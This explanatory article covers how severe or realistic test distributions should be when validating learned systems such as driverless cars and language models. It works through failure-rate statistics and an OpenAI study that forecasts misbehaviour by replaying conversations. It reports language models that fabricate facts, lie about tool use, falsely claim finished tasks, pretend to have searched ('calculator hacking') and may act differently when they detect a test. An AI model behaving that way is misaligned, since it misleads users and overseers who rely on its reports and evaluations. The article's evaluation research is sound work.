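# How Pessimistic Should Test Distributions Be When Validating Learned Systems?

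## Test distributions, severity and realism

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, while ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The software that steers a driverless car is usually learned, as are many robot controllers and all large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece). Developers test such systems before release, and regulators or customers may test them again. The possible situations are practically endless, so testers have to choose which to include, and their choice largely determines the result. For example, a car that crosses an empty car park a thousand times without a collision could still be unsafe in city traffic.

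The test distribution gives the probability that each situation appears in the test. Choosing it means deciding, among other things, how much harder the test should be than real use. Software engineers faced that choice long before machine learning, but learned systems make it harder to avoid. When conventional software fails a test, an engineer can usually find the responsible lines and correct them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that a neural network has no such lines. Some wrong answers will always remain, so a single one proves little, and only a failure rate over many tests can support a verdict. That rate depends on how often each situation appears in the test.

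### Failure probability and the worst case

Let $P$ be the operating distribution, the probabilities with which the system will meet situations in real use. A situation $x$ might be a junction with its traffic and weather, or a conversation up to the user's latest message. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the system fails when it meets $x$. This is a probability rather than a yes or no because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a study of simulated driving and walking, uses nearly the same set-up. The tester chooses the starting conditions but cannot observe or control chance events in the environment and in the system's own behaviour.

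The failure probability under $P$ is the average of $f$, with each situation counting in proportion to how often it occurs:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x).$$

A tester who draws situations from another distribution $Q$ estimates the same kind of average with $Q(x)$ in place of $P(x)$, so the same system gets a different figure. A worst-case test ignores the weights and takes the largest value, $\max_x f(x)$, over the situations the tester admits. It can therefore be used when nobody knows how often each situation occurs, but it does not distinguish a daily hazard from one that a whole fleet of cars will meet once in a century.

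These formulas treat failure as all or nothing, so a scraped bumper counts the same as a fatal crash unless the tester defines failure more narrowly. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) makes the same simplification for ordinary software, and notes that one can apply the analysis separately to failures with a given level of consequences. Below, "severity" therefore means how hard the test is, not how bad the damage would be.

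### One system, three figures

Suppose that the situations a system meets fall into three classes, with the following hypothetical numbers.

| Class | Share of use | Failure probability | Failures per million situations in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 0.99% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Extreme | 0.01% | 1 in 5 | 20 |

Each entry in the last column is the share of use times the failure probability, scaled to a million situations. The column adds up to 30.89, so the failure probability under $P$ is about 3.09 in 100,000, or one in 32,400. Nearly two thirds of failures come from a class that makes up 0.01% of use.

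A tester who knows nothing about the shares, or does not care about them, might run equal numbers of tests in each class. The average is then

$$\frac{0.000001 + 0.001 + 0.2}{3} \approx 0.067,$$

or 6.7%. A tester who wants the worst class reports 20%. These figures are about 2,200 and 6,500 times the failure probability under $P$, and there is no arithmetical mistake in any of them. They are averages of the same $f$ with different weights.

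Severe tests do not always magnify the failure probability in use by the same factor for every system, so a system that does better on a severe test can do worse in use. For example, a rival system might handle extreme situations better, failing in 1 of 10, and hard ones worse, failing in 1 of 200, with the same record on ordinary situations. The rival's failure rate would be half as high on the worst class (10% against 20%) and about half as high when the three classes are weighted equally (3.5% against 6.7%). In actual use, however, it would fail about twice as often, 6.05 times in 100,000 against 3.09, because hard situations are 99 times as common as extreme ones. A buyer who relied on the pessimistic figures would therefore pick the wrong system.

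### Severity and realism

Severity is how much weight a test gives, compared with real use, to situations likely to make the system fail. A pessimistic test is a severe one. In the three-class example, the extreme class has a weight of 0.0001 under $P$, one third in the equal mix, and 1 when the tester tests only that class. Realism is how closely the test situations and their frequencies match those of real use. A test can match one without matching the other.

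A test can present realistic situations at unrealistic frequencies. Wiesbrock imagines a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and gets 95% of cats right but only 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. A colleague uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Every photograph in both tests is genuine, but dogs are the harder class, so the colleague ran the more severe test, probably without meaning to.

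Testers often distort the test distribution deliberately. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid body that has to stay on its feet. With starting poses drawn at random from the operating distribution, a typical version of the controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A search that ran only the poses predicted to be dangerous found a fall after about 33 attempts. The search chose among poses from the same distribution, so the body could meet any one of them in use, though it would hardly ever meet 33 such poses in a row. Language model developers do something similar. The system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports results on conversations that represent difficult examples from production data, chosen around cases where existing models had not yet responded ideally. The company warns that the error rates are "not representative of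 average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for "challenging" and "representative" prompts in its table of contents.

Tests can also contain situations that could not occur, or that no system could survive. This is a recurring problem in simulated driving, where a program steers the surrounding cars to provoke a crash. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such programs for exploiting impossible accelerations or timing, producing crashes that "conflate difficulty with physical invalidity". The tester learns nothing about the quality of the driving from a crash that no braking or steering could have prevented. The tester wants preventable collisions, meaning those that a stated benchmark driver would have avoided, or that the system could have avoided within the vehicle's physical limits.

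*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a test can be severe without being realistic. It compared five programs that generate dangerous traffic from recorded scenes, measuring how often the traffic hit a car that merely followed its recorded path and how often a planner that could react got through safely. On one large dataset, the program with the most collisions caused them in 91.5% of its scenes, but the planner got through only 32.4% safely. Cui and colleagues' own program caused collisions in 76.1% of its scenes, and the planner got through 86.5% safely. They conclude that most of the crashes from the more aggressive program were unavoidable in theory. That goes somewhat further than the measurement, since a scene that defeats one planner may be easy for a better one, and Ruan and colleagues warn against confusing the limits of a controller with the limits of physics.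 Cui and colleagues had also used the same planner to gather part of the data that taught their program which scenes are solvable, which probably inflates its score. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter, because ranking the programs by collisions alone would put first the one whose scenes are least useful for judging driving skill.

A tester can correct some of these departures from realism afterwards, but not others. Wrong frequencies can be corrected if the right ones are known. The cat and dog testers, for example, could each have arrived at 90.7% by weighting their results to match the German ratio. But an impossible situation has probability zero under $P$, so its correct weight is zero, and testing it contributes nothing to an estimate of the failure probability. The literature on simulated traffic often calls the competing aims of severity and realism *criticality* and *validity*,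 and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) treats balancing them as the central challenge in generating dangerous scenarios.

Language models can also show evaluation awareness, which means recognizing that they are being tested rather than used for real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may lead a model to behave differently. If it does, $f$ itself changes between test and use, and reweighting the situations cannot correct for that.

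### Finding faults and estimating a rate

How severe a test should be depends first on what it is for. Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which aims to find defects so they can be repaired, from operational testing, which aims to gain confidence that the software is reliable enough for its purpose. The same division appears in recent work on autonomous systems. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both the search for failures and the estimation of failure probability.

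A tester who wants to find faults should focus on the situations where they are most likely. Uesato and colleagues give a small theorem for the limiting case, in which the tester already knows $f$. The quickest way to see a failure is then to run the situation with the highest $f$ repeatedly. In the three-class example, a tester who runs only extreme situations sees a failure every five tests on average, compared with every 32,400 tests for one who samples from $P$. When the goal is to find faults, the frequencies don't need to be realistic, but the situations should still be possible, or engineers will spend their time on repairs that no user needs.

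To estimate a system's reliability, the tester needs either situations in the proportions of real use or a known way to correct for different proportions. If the system fails in twenty of a hundred extreme situations, the tester learns a good deal about how it handles such situations but nothing about how often it will meet them. Fixing those twenty failures doesn't establish the reliability of the repaired system, which needs a new measurement.

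The purposes are not entirely separate, because frequencies also matter to the person doing the repairs. In the three-class example, the search for failures happens to find the ones most worth repairing, since removing every extreme failure would cut the failure probability in use by about 65%. If extreme situations were a thousand times rarer and nothing else changed, the search would find them just as quickly, but they would account for less than 0.2% of failures in use, and nearly all the benefit would come from repairing failures in the hard class. Frankl and colleagues found some cases where hunting for faults leaves the program more reliable and others where imitating use does.

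### From the operating distribution to the worst case

The available methods lie between the plain average under $P$ and the maximum of $f$. Naturalistic testing stays closest to $P$ because testers sample situations from real use or build a set that matches it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers deployment simulation for language models, in which developers feed a new model real earlier conversations and use the share of bad replies as a forecast. Importance sampling draws hard cases more often than they occur, then weights each result so that the estimate still refers to $P$. It therefore selects severe tests without making the estimate itself more severe.

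Other methods make the figure more pessimistic. An evaluator who doubts $P$ can put every distribution that seems possible into an uncertainty set and report the highest failure probability among them. The set is often restricted by a density-ratio cap, which limits how many times more likely any situation can be than it is under $P$. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) instead requires good behaviour under all but a small fraction of possible disturbances. In the three-class example, a tolerance of 0.01% would be just enough to exclude the extreme class, and the highest failure probability among the remaining classes would be 1 in 1,000 rather than 20%. The excluded class causes most failures in use, even though the tolerance sounds strict.

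Failure search looks for any situation in which the system fails, regardless of how often that situation occurs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from a search for the *most likely* failure, which uses $P$ to find the failure most likely to occur in real use. A full worst-case test, the most pessimistic of the three, reports the maximum of $f$ over every situation the tester allows, however rare.

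## Testing under expected conditions

Naturalistic testing is the most direct way to estimate a failure probability. The tester records how people use the system or, if it is new, how people do the job it will take over. The tester then turns the records into a simulator or a list of situations with frequencies, draws test situations at random, and counts the failures. Deployment simulation does the same for language models. If the draws follow the operating distribution $P$, the share of tests that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. The tester doesn't need to reweight the results or guess which situations are dangerous.

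The drawback is that most of the tests are easy. A sample of 10,000 situations from the three-class example would contain about 9,900 ordinary ones, 99 hard ones and a single extreme one, although the extreme class causes most of the failures.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers had worked out this procedure by the 1980s. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's operational profile as the inputs it receives in use and their relative frequencies. Engineers estimate the frequencies by talking to customers and, if necessary, studying existing systems. The tester then selects test cases in proportion to those frequencies, records the processor time between failures, and stops when a statistical model shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the failure rate is low enough. In the article's worked example, a team saw 98 failures in about 11 hours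 of processor time, repairing faults as it went. It could then be 95% confident that the program failed no more than 1.467 times per hour. The release target was 0.05 failures per hour, so the team needed to continue testing.

Musa and Ackerman also let testers depart from the profile by skipping repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, which makes the test more severe than real use. In the example, this doubles the failure rate, so the engineers halve the measured rate to predict the rate in the field. The same correction factor may not work for another program, as with the rival system in the three-class example.

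### Simulated traffic

A list of inputs is enough to test an electronic mail program but not a driving system, because other road users react to the car under test. Testers therefore build simulators of ordinary traffic, which researchers call naturalistic driving environments. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built one for highways from recordings made by instrumented cars in two University of Michigan programmes. They sorted the recordings into six kinds of encounter, such as following another car or cutting in. They reduced a driver's choices to 33 actions: a left lane change, a right lane change, or one of 31 levels of acceleration. For each combination of speeds and distances, they counted how often real drivers took each action. Every surrounding car in the simulator draws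 its next action from those counts once a second.

The choice of recordings determines which $P$ the simulator represents. Feng and colleagues kept only recordings of highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads in daylight, so a failure probability measured in their simulator applies to those conditions and not to rain or darkness.

To check the simulator, they ran it for about 20,000 kilometres and found that the speeds and the gaps between cars closely matched the recordings. That is good evidence about normal driving but not about crashes, which are too rare to show up in such a comparison. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, put the human crash rate at about one per million miles, which is roughly 80 times the distance simulated.

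Yan and colleagues also tried to reproduce crashes accurately in a simulation of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They trained a neural network to predict how all the drivers would move next. Because its training data contained so few dangerous moments, the network alone could produce far too many crashes. They added a step that detects an approaching conflict and usually steers the cars apart, but lets a fraction of conflicts continue. They compared the simulated traffic with real traffic on speeds, distances, yielding, crash rate, crash types, crash severity and how narrowly cars missed each other. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the cars crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in real traffic.

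That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan and colleagues tuned the fraction of conflicts to fit real crash statistics. The match on yielding and near misses is probably better evidence. Yan and colleagues also note that people may drive differently around a driverless car, which recordings of human traffic cannot show.

The same caution applies to a more recent simulator of city streets. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring car, then adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, they report 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.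 They had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

The effect of simulator error depends on the system under test. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in an adversarial version of the environment to save time. They estimated that it crashes about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. If the simulator were wrong by a factor of two, Autoware would still be far from safe, but the same error could change the conclusion about a system that drives about as safely as a person.

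### How many passes are enough

Suppose the tester draws $n$ situations independently from $P$ and the system passes every one. If its failure probability $p$ were $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance of such a run would be

$$(1-p)^n \le (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The tester can therefore claim that $p$ is below $\varepsilon$ with confidence

$$C = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

In other words, a system with a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ or worse would have failed at least once with probability $C$ or more. Solving for $n$ gives

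$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 95% confidence the numerator is $-\ln 0.05$, or almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ passes.

To show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4,600 passes. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602, while the formula above gives 4,603. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely would explain the difference.

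Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more often than the one in the three-class example (3.09 failures in 100,000) takes about 97,000 tests without a failure. But the example system fails about once in 32,000 tests, so it would average three failures in that many tests and has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail no more than once in about 920,000 tests, about 28 times less often than the claim requires. A zero-failure test therefore rejects many systems that meet the requirement.

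The tester can continue after a failure and estimate the failure rate from the count. Three failures in 97,000 tests would give the right rate for the example system, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 9 in 100,000. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either side of the estimate would take nearly 100 failures, which would require about three million tests.

These calculations depend on conditions that the test results cannot confirm. Bishop and colleagues list two: the tester must recognise every failure without raising false alarms, and must select each case with the same probability as it has in use. The system must also stay the same throughout. Any doubt about these conditions lowers the confidence below $C$, usually by an amount that is hard to calculate.

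Bishop and colleagues describe how this went at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but in the early 1990s the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and an analysis of the code. Engineers ran extensive tests representative of operation only after regulators had licensed the reactor, and these tests supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. By the formula above, the original target would have needed ten times as many tests.

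### Miles on public roads

The human fatality rate is a much harder target. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate). This figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report. If some deaths occur during testing, showing that the fleet's rate is 20% lower than the human rate would take about 5 billion miles. *Driving to Safety* concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive such distances, so test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

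Ten years later that conclusion still holds for testing before release, but 275 million miles is no longer an unrealistic distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, gives a total of 170.7 million for Waymo's four main cities three months earlier. At that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. However, it drove these miles in service on public roads, not in a trial before release. The software also changed during that service, and the crash reports in the insurance study cover three versions over ten months.

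Current practice is to compare the fleet with human drivers on events more common than deaths, which requires far fewer miles. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. These results are evidence about deaths only to the extent that whatever prevents the more common crashes also prevents fatal ones.

Evidence from before the road test can also reduce the mileage required. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because a simple and well-checked safety system can stop the car. Even on the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief, 69 million miles without a death would be enough. If the assessor starts with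 only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. Most of the reduction comes from the prior belief, so the evidence for it needs as much scrutiny as the road test.

### Easy places and changing conditions

A fleet collects evidence where it operates, and a company has good reasons to start where driving is easy. The insurance study gives crash reports and estimated mileage for Waymo's four main cities between June 2025 and April 2026, from which readers can calculate each city's crash rate.

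| City | Estimated driverless miles (millions) | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.2 |

The overall rate is 5.6 crashes per million miles. If each city had equal mileage, the same cars on the same streets would have a rate of 6.8. The counts don't separate crashes by fault, and the study divided the miles according to each city's share since service began, which probably credits Phoenix, the oldest service, with too many recent miles. Still, the differences between cities are large, and Phoenix has the most weight in the overall rate.

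Part of the difference may reflect the cities, since people also crash more in some places than in others. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, allowed for this in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same locations. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

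Waymo argues that its safety record carries over to new places. In a June 2026 update, it reports 86% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. That distance is too short to show whether Waymo also has fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would average about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. With an average that low, they would have none about 30% of the time.

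Zhao and colleagues calculate how far evidence from one city can count in another. Suppose a fleet has driven the 69 million miles required in City A and then moves to City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous, the fleet needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than City A required. The same figures apply when a developer replaces the software with a version that is probably no worse.

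### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues argue against testing only extreme situations, even though naturalistic tests produce failures slowly. They say that a learned driver's failures are hard to predict and can occur during routine driving. They cite a study as showing that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

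The text of the study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), does not give that figure. It reports that about 5% of the crashes happened at roadworks or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. The claim presumably comes from subtracting both from 100%, which leaves about 93%. If so, "unusual road conditions" does not include bad weather. Only 73% of the crashes happened in clear weather, and 11% happened in rain.

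The set of crashes is also broader than the claim suggests. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver to supervise them. The other 1,099 involved vehicles equipped for full self-driving, but a person was sometimes driving. These vehicles rear-ended human-driven ones in 67 collisions, and were under manual control in 72% of them. In another 252 collisions, a human-driven vehicle rear-ended the automated one, which does not necessarily mean that the automated system failed.

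More importantly, these are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. If 99% of driving and 93% of crashes happen in ordinary conditions, a mile in unusual conditions is about seven times as dangerous as an ordinary one. The figure suggests that a test programme confined to roadworks and reckless drivers would miss the circumstances of most crashes, but it doesn't show that testing in ordinary conditions finds failures fastest.

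A better argument for including ordinary situations, which does not depend on the 90%, is that a tester who runs only extreme cases has to know in advance which cases will be difficult for the system. A learned system may have trouble with something that people find easy. Autoware, for example, stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that its developers fixed after Liu and colleagues reported it. In the three-class example, testing only the extreme class would miss about a third of the failures in use, and it would not show whether an update had made the system worse at ordinary situations.

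### Staged deployment

When no feasible test is long enough, a developer can release the system on a small scale and keep expanding as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much confidence this common practice justifies. They consider the probability that the fleet will get through a stated amount of future operation without a mishap, rather than the failure rate per mile. For a pilot fleet, the claim might cover only the next few months, which makes it much easier to support.

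The calculation begins with the assessor's probability $\pi$, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, let it fail on each trip with some unknown probability $q$. After $T$ trips without a mishap, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of at least one mishap in the next $kT$ trips as

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\left[(1-q)^{T}-(1-q)^{(k+1)T}\right]}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-q)^{T}}.$$

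Nobody knows $q$, so the assessor uses the value that makes this chance largest. If $q$ were high, the system would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, the system would probably survive the next period too, so the worst value lies in between. With $\pi = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, the chance of a mishap is at most about 6%, however large $T$ is. After a clean record, the assessor can therefore be about 94% confident of no mishap over a future period five times as long. The assessor is pessimistic about $q$, but the test conditions still match real use.

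If a fleet stays the same size, two months without a mishap would cover the remaining ten months of the year. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet drives the covered mileage sooner, so a clean first year covers only about another year and a half. Five clean years would cover the next 7.2 years at that steady rate, but only 5.8 if production then doubled.

The result depends heavily on $\pi$. At 95% confidence, a prior of 0.92 supports a prediction for a future period five times as long as the past one, but a prior of 0.5 supports one for only a fifth of the past period. The three-class system has a 97% chance of getting through its first 1,000 situations without failure. If it does, an assessor who had been 90% sure that it was free of faults would be 94% confident that it would get through the next 5,000, when the true chance is 86%. The 94% is a sound average over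 systems for which a 90% prior is accurate, and this system is among the 10% of them that have faults. If assessors habitually set their priors too high, however, the average will also be wrong.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider the method suitable for machines with limited tasks in controlled surroundings, such as a heavy truck in a mine, and for the early period of a consumer car. A complex car is unlikely to be free of faults, so for such a car they replace "no faults" with a failure probability below some very low bound. Even an acceptable car will eventually have mishaps. A car that meets a target of one mishap per 100 million kilometres has a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million, and the method gives no confidence after a single mishap. The calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. A developer who updates the software or moves into a harder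 city can keep counting the earlier trips only after showing that the change has not made the system less safe.

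## Replaying real conversations to test a language model

A developer who replaces a widely used language model already has a large record of the situations the new model will face. Testers can also reproduce a recorded conversation far more exactly than a traffic scene. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use both advantages in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their deployment simulation is naturalistic testing with an operating distribution taken from the previous model.

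### From old conversations to a forecast

The tester draws user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic and deletes everything that came after each one in its conversation. The new model then writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches the replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and the tester adds any important ones to the list of kinds to measure. For each kind on the list, a grader, which is a second language model, follows fixed instructions to decide whether a reply shows that misbehaviour. If the developer releases the new model, the tester runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the results with the forecast from the replayed ones.

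Let $f_c(h)$ be the probability that the new model $X$ commits misbehaviour $c$ when it replies to conversation $h$. The forecast estimates

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}[f_c(h)],$$

where $D_Y$ is the distribution of conversations that people had with the old model $Y$. The real rate is the average of $f_c$ over the conversations people go on to have with $X$. The forecast will therefore be accurate if people use the new model much as they used the old one, and if the model behaves in the test as it does in the product.

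The tester generates only one reply per conversation, so they don't need a simulated user. A single reply doesn't capture how the new model's replies would affect what the user writes next in real use. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each supplied about 200,000 conversations, and GPT-5.4 supplied 700,000. Williams and colleagues left out users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, corporate accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

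The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes or encourages, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. All are uncommon, with rates in GPT-5.4's real traffic ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

The same graders produce the forecast and check it, so a close match shows only that the method predicts the graders' decisions. If a grader missed half of all invented search results both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated, but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. To detect deception, the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning as evidence of its intent.

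### Against prompts that had caused failures

OpenAI already had a more severe test, Challenging Prompts, made up of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the twenty categories. Williams and colleagues compared how well the two methods predicted whether each misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all twenty categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with changes that large.

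Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases the gap is much smaller, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For changes below 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

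A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it is more useful to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a change that large. According to the published rates for the nine comparable categories, the simulation predicted such a change 12 times and got the direction right in 10.

The comparison also shows how a severe test can mislead. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate of such failures in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues fitted a curve for each category to convert Challenging Prompts scores into real rates. The curve for non-violent crime predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, while the simulation predicted 12.0. The curve was a weak baseline, though, because it was based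 on only three earlier models.

Over all nine categories, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better on average than those from Challenging Prompts, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. These beat Challenging Prompts by a margin that could easily have been chance ($p = 0.13$). After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before looking at the outcomes. These did much better ($p = 0.006$). The team then corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues do not count the result as confirmation.

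### Against the same rate as last time

A simpler forecast is that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did not beat this forecast overall. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies for six of the twenty categories.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
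| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer in the first three rows, and repeating the old rate was closer in the last three. To combine the categories, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

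where $K$ is the number of bad replies among the $N$ that the graders checked after release. A lower score is better, and the best possible forecast is $p = K/N$. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ on the test of whether it was better).

The average depends heavily on a few categories. A factor-of-two error affects it about a hundred times as much for a behaviour seen in 300 of 100,000 replies as for one seen in 3. Leaving out the fabricated facts category would have put the simulation ahead on average, while leaving out lying about tools would have more than doubled the margin by which it lost.

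Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the simpler forecast, and that the simulation has some constant bias. For harassment, for example, it gave rates of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both well below the real ones. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

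Across the three releases that the team forecast, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The size of a typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater.

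The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The method did better with GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared. When the team later simulated that release, the automated audit found the behaviour, and if run before release it would have done so before any user encountered it. However, calculator hacking is the only new misbehaviour on which the team could test the audit.

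### Separating two kinds of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so apart from sampling noise, any remaining difference came from the setting. For each category, the total error is the product of two ratios:

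$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulated setting, and the second compares the simulated setting with the real product. The errors can cancel. If old conversations halved the rate and the simulated setting doubled it, the forecast would be correct only by chance.

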